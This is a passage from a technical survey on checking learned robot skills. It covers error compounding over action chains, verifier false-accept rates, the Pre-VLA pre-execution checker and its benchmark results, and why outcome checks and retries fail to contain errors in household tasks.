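Let γ be the highest probability, over all states where success is still possible, that the next action is valid and keeps the goal reachable. A task of T actions then succeeds with probability at most γᵀ, so small error rates compound as they do in a chain of skills. A missed grasp keeps the goal reachable if there is time to try again, so this bound falls quickly only when mistakes are irreversible or time is short.

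A planner can propose several plans and have a verifier choose one. Suppose the verifier accepts 95 per cent of valid plans and 2 per cent of invalid ones. If one proposal in five is valid, 92 per cent of the accepted plans are valid. But if only one in 10,000 is valid, a million proposals contain 100 valid plans. The verifier accepts 95 of these and almost 20,000 invalid plans, so the first plan it accepts is almost certainly invalid.

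Soh and Lim show that the planner has to improve its proposals as it searches. If the share of valid plans falls exponentially with the length of the task, filtering complete plans takes exponentially many attempts. If feedback multiplies the share of valid proposals by a constant factor each round, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to the length of the task. For example, if one in 10,000 proposals is valid at first, doubling that share 13 times would make most proposals valid. Even then, the verifier in the example would have about a one-in-five chance of accepting an invalid plan during the search.

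These results favour checking after each skill, because the planner can discard a bad start before adding more steps. But they assume that the verifier's error rates hold for every proposal, and tests of a learned verifier usually measure only its average error rates.

### Pre-VLA: a learned check before each chunk

In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network to score chunks of five actions before a simulated robot executes them. The network receives the instruction, images, robot state and proposed chunk. If the chunk's score is too low, the VLA generates another, up to five candidates per decision.

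The training labels came from a critic, a network that had learned to estimate how well a task would turn out. A chunk counted as valid if its critic score, after a penalty for failures soon afterwards, was above a threshold. The label "valid" therefore reflects another learned model's estimate and does not establish that the chunk is free of collisions.

On the test data, Pre-VLA wrongly passed 2 per cent of invalid chunks and wrongly rejected 4.9 per cent of valid ones. Sun and colleagues then ran 10,000 episodes on each of four groups of LIBERO tasks, using the VLA RynnVLA-002.

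| Tasks | VLA alone | With Pre-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| Spatial relations | 39.5% | 45.7% |
| Long tasks | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Objects | 1.1% | 4.0% |
| Average | 30.79% | 37.62% |

Choosing randomly from the candidates gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the network's judgements. But the VLA was weak in this test compared with the policies of Wang and colleagues, which reached 97.4 per cent on the same benchmark. Each check took about 184 milliseconds on average. With the extra candidates, the average time per decision rose from 614 to 1,098 milliseconds.

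Pre-VLA can also allow dangerous actions. It doesn't check the first 20 steps, and if all five candidate chunks fail, the robot executes the one with the best predicted outcome, even if that chunk is dangerous. A runtime that protects people would need the option to stop the robot instead.

Even with that option, the checker would provide evidence rather than proof. BehaVerify could tabulate a small network's outputs for every input, but nobody can do this for a checker that takes camera images. Tests can bound how often such a checker is wrong on data similar to the test data, but they don't show that it's right about any particular new image.

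The experiment doesn't show that Pre-VLA makes the robot safer either, because it mainly measures task success. Like the scooping robot's certificates, this measure can miss an accident on the way to a correct end state. So can Wang and colleagues' success rates, because the simulator checks only the outcome.

### Skills that end in unfamiliar states

Demonstrations usually show a skill starting from a tidy state because a person has just completed the previous step properly. In a chain of skills, `pick` might start with the cup at the edge of the image or the arm in an unusual position, even though the previous skill met its contract.

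This is why the household skills of Rui and colleagues did so much better alone than in sequence. They sorted 130 failed skill attempts from ten complete tasks by their apparent cause:

| Apparent cause | Failed attempts |
|---|---|
| The robot reached the object but failed to grasp, operate or place it | 58 |
| The target was out of view, or the robot chose the wrong object | 37 |
| Navigation stopped too far away for the next skill | 35 |

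The causes come from a vision-language model's explanations, so the counts are approximate. Only the last row clearly shows one skill failing to prepare for the next. Rui and colleagues believe the other failures also come from unfamiliar starting states, since the same policies usually succeeded when they started from tidy ones. They couldn't restore a tidy state during a run to test this, but Wagh and colleagues did so in other kitchen tasks and recovered most of the lost success.

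One remedy is a stricter postcondition. Rui and colleagues first counted a navigation skill as successful if the robot had reached the target's area, but later required the target to be within arm's reach. With the stricter check, the robot made 99 navigation attempts instead of 74 and completed one of ten tasks instead of none. The completed task was turning on a radio, which had failed before because the robot stood too far away.

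They also propose generating the extra condition from the next call. The target would have to be within the gripper's reach before `pick`, and the handle would have to be within reach before `open_door`. This resembles the inclusion test E(A) ⊆ I(B), but it uses camera images to check one actual state instead of all possible end states. A person must also guess which conditions matter to the policy, and a check for "within reach" would miss odd lighting or a potato in the bowl.

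### Whether checks and retries contain the errors

A learned skill doesn't have to be perfect if its mistakes stay small. Designers can limit mistakes by keeping chunks short, checking the outcome, and calling a fallback skill when something goes wrong. EmbodiedSkills follows this reasoning, and its ablation supports part of it, since policies that depend on subgoals do much better when a verifier decides when to continue.

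The household experiments are a harder test, with reference plans of 4 to 26 steps. The robot used time limits, outcome checks and replanning, but completed only one task in ten. Three things limited what these measures could achieve.

The checks can be wrong. Two people reviewed 21 of the verifier's failure decisions and agreed with 20, but this review did not measure how often the verifier accepts a skill that has failed. In one attempt to hide Easter eggs, it accepted nine skill calls. A person who watched the videos of all three attempts at this task found that the robot had completed none of the 12 reference steps. Some accepted calls may have been useful steps outside the reference plan, but others were probably false passes.

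Retries help less when the cause of a failure stays the same. If a skill failed at random half the time, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94 per cent of the time. But if the policy fails because the box is at an angle that wasn't in its training data, a second attempt from the same position will probably fail too. In one of three runs of a box-moving task, 31 of 44 skill attempts failed, and all three runs completed exactly three of the ten reference steps. A fallback skill that moves the robot or the object to a familiar position would help more, but if that skill is also learned, it needs training data from such failures. Rui and colleagues haven't yet compared runs with and without recovery.

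The check may also come too late to prevent harm. Their verifier checked the images every 200 simulator steps, or about every seven seconds. If the tea robot tipped the cup one second after a check, the verifier could not detect the spill until the next check, almost six seconds later. Checking after shorter chunks reduces this delay but still can't undo a spill. Preventing one requires a limit that applies during the movement, such as a bound on how far the gripper may tilt while it holds a full cup.
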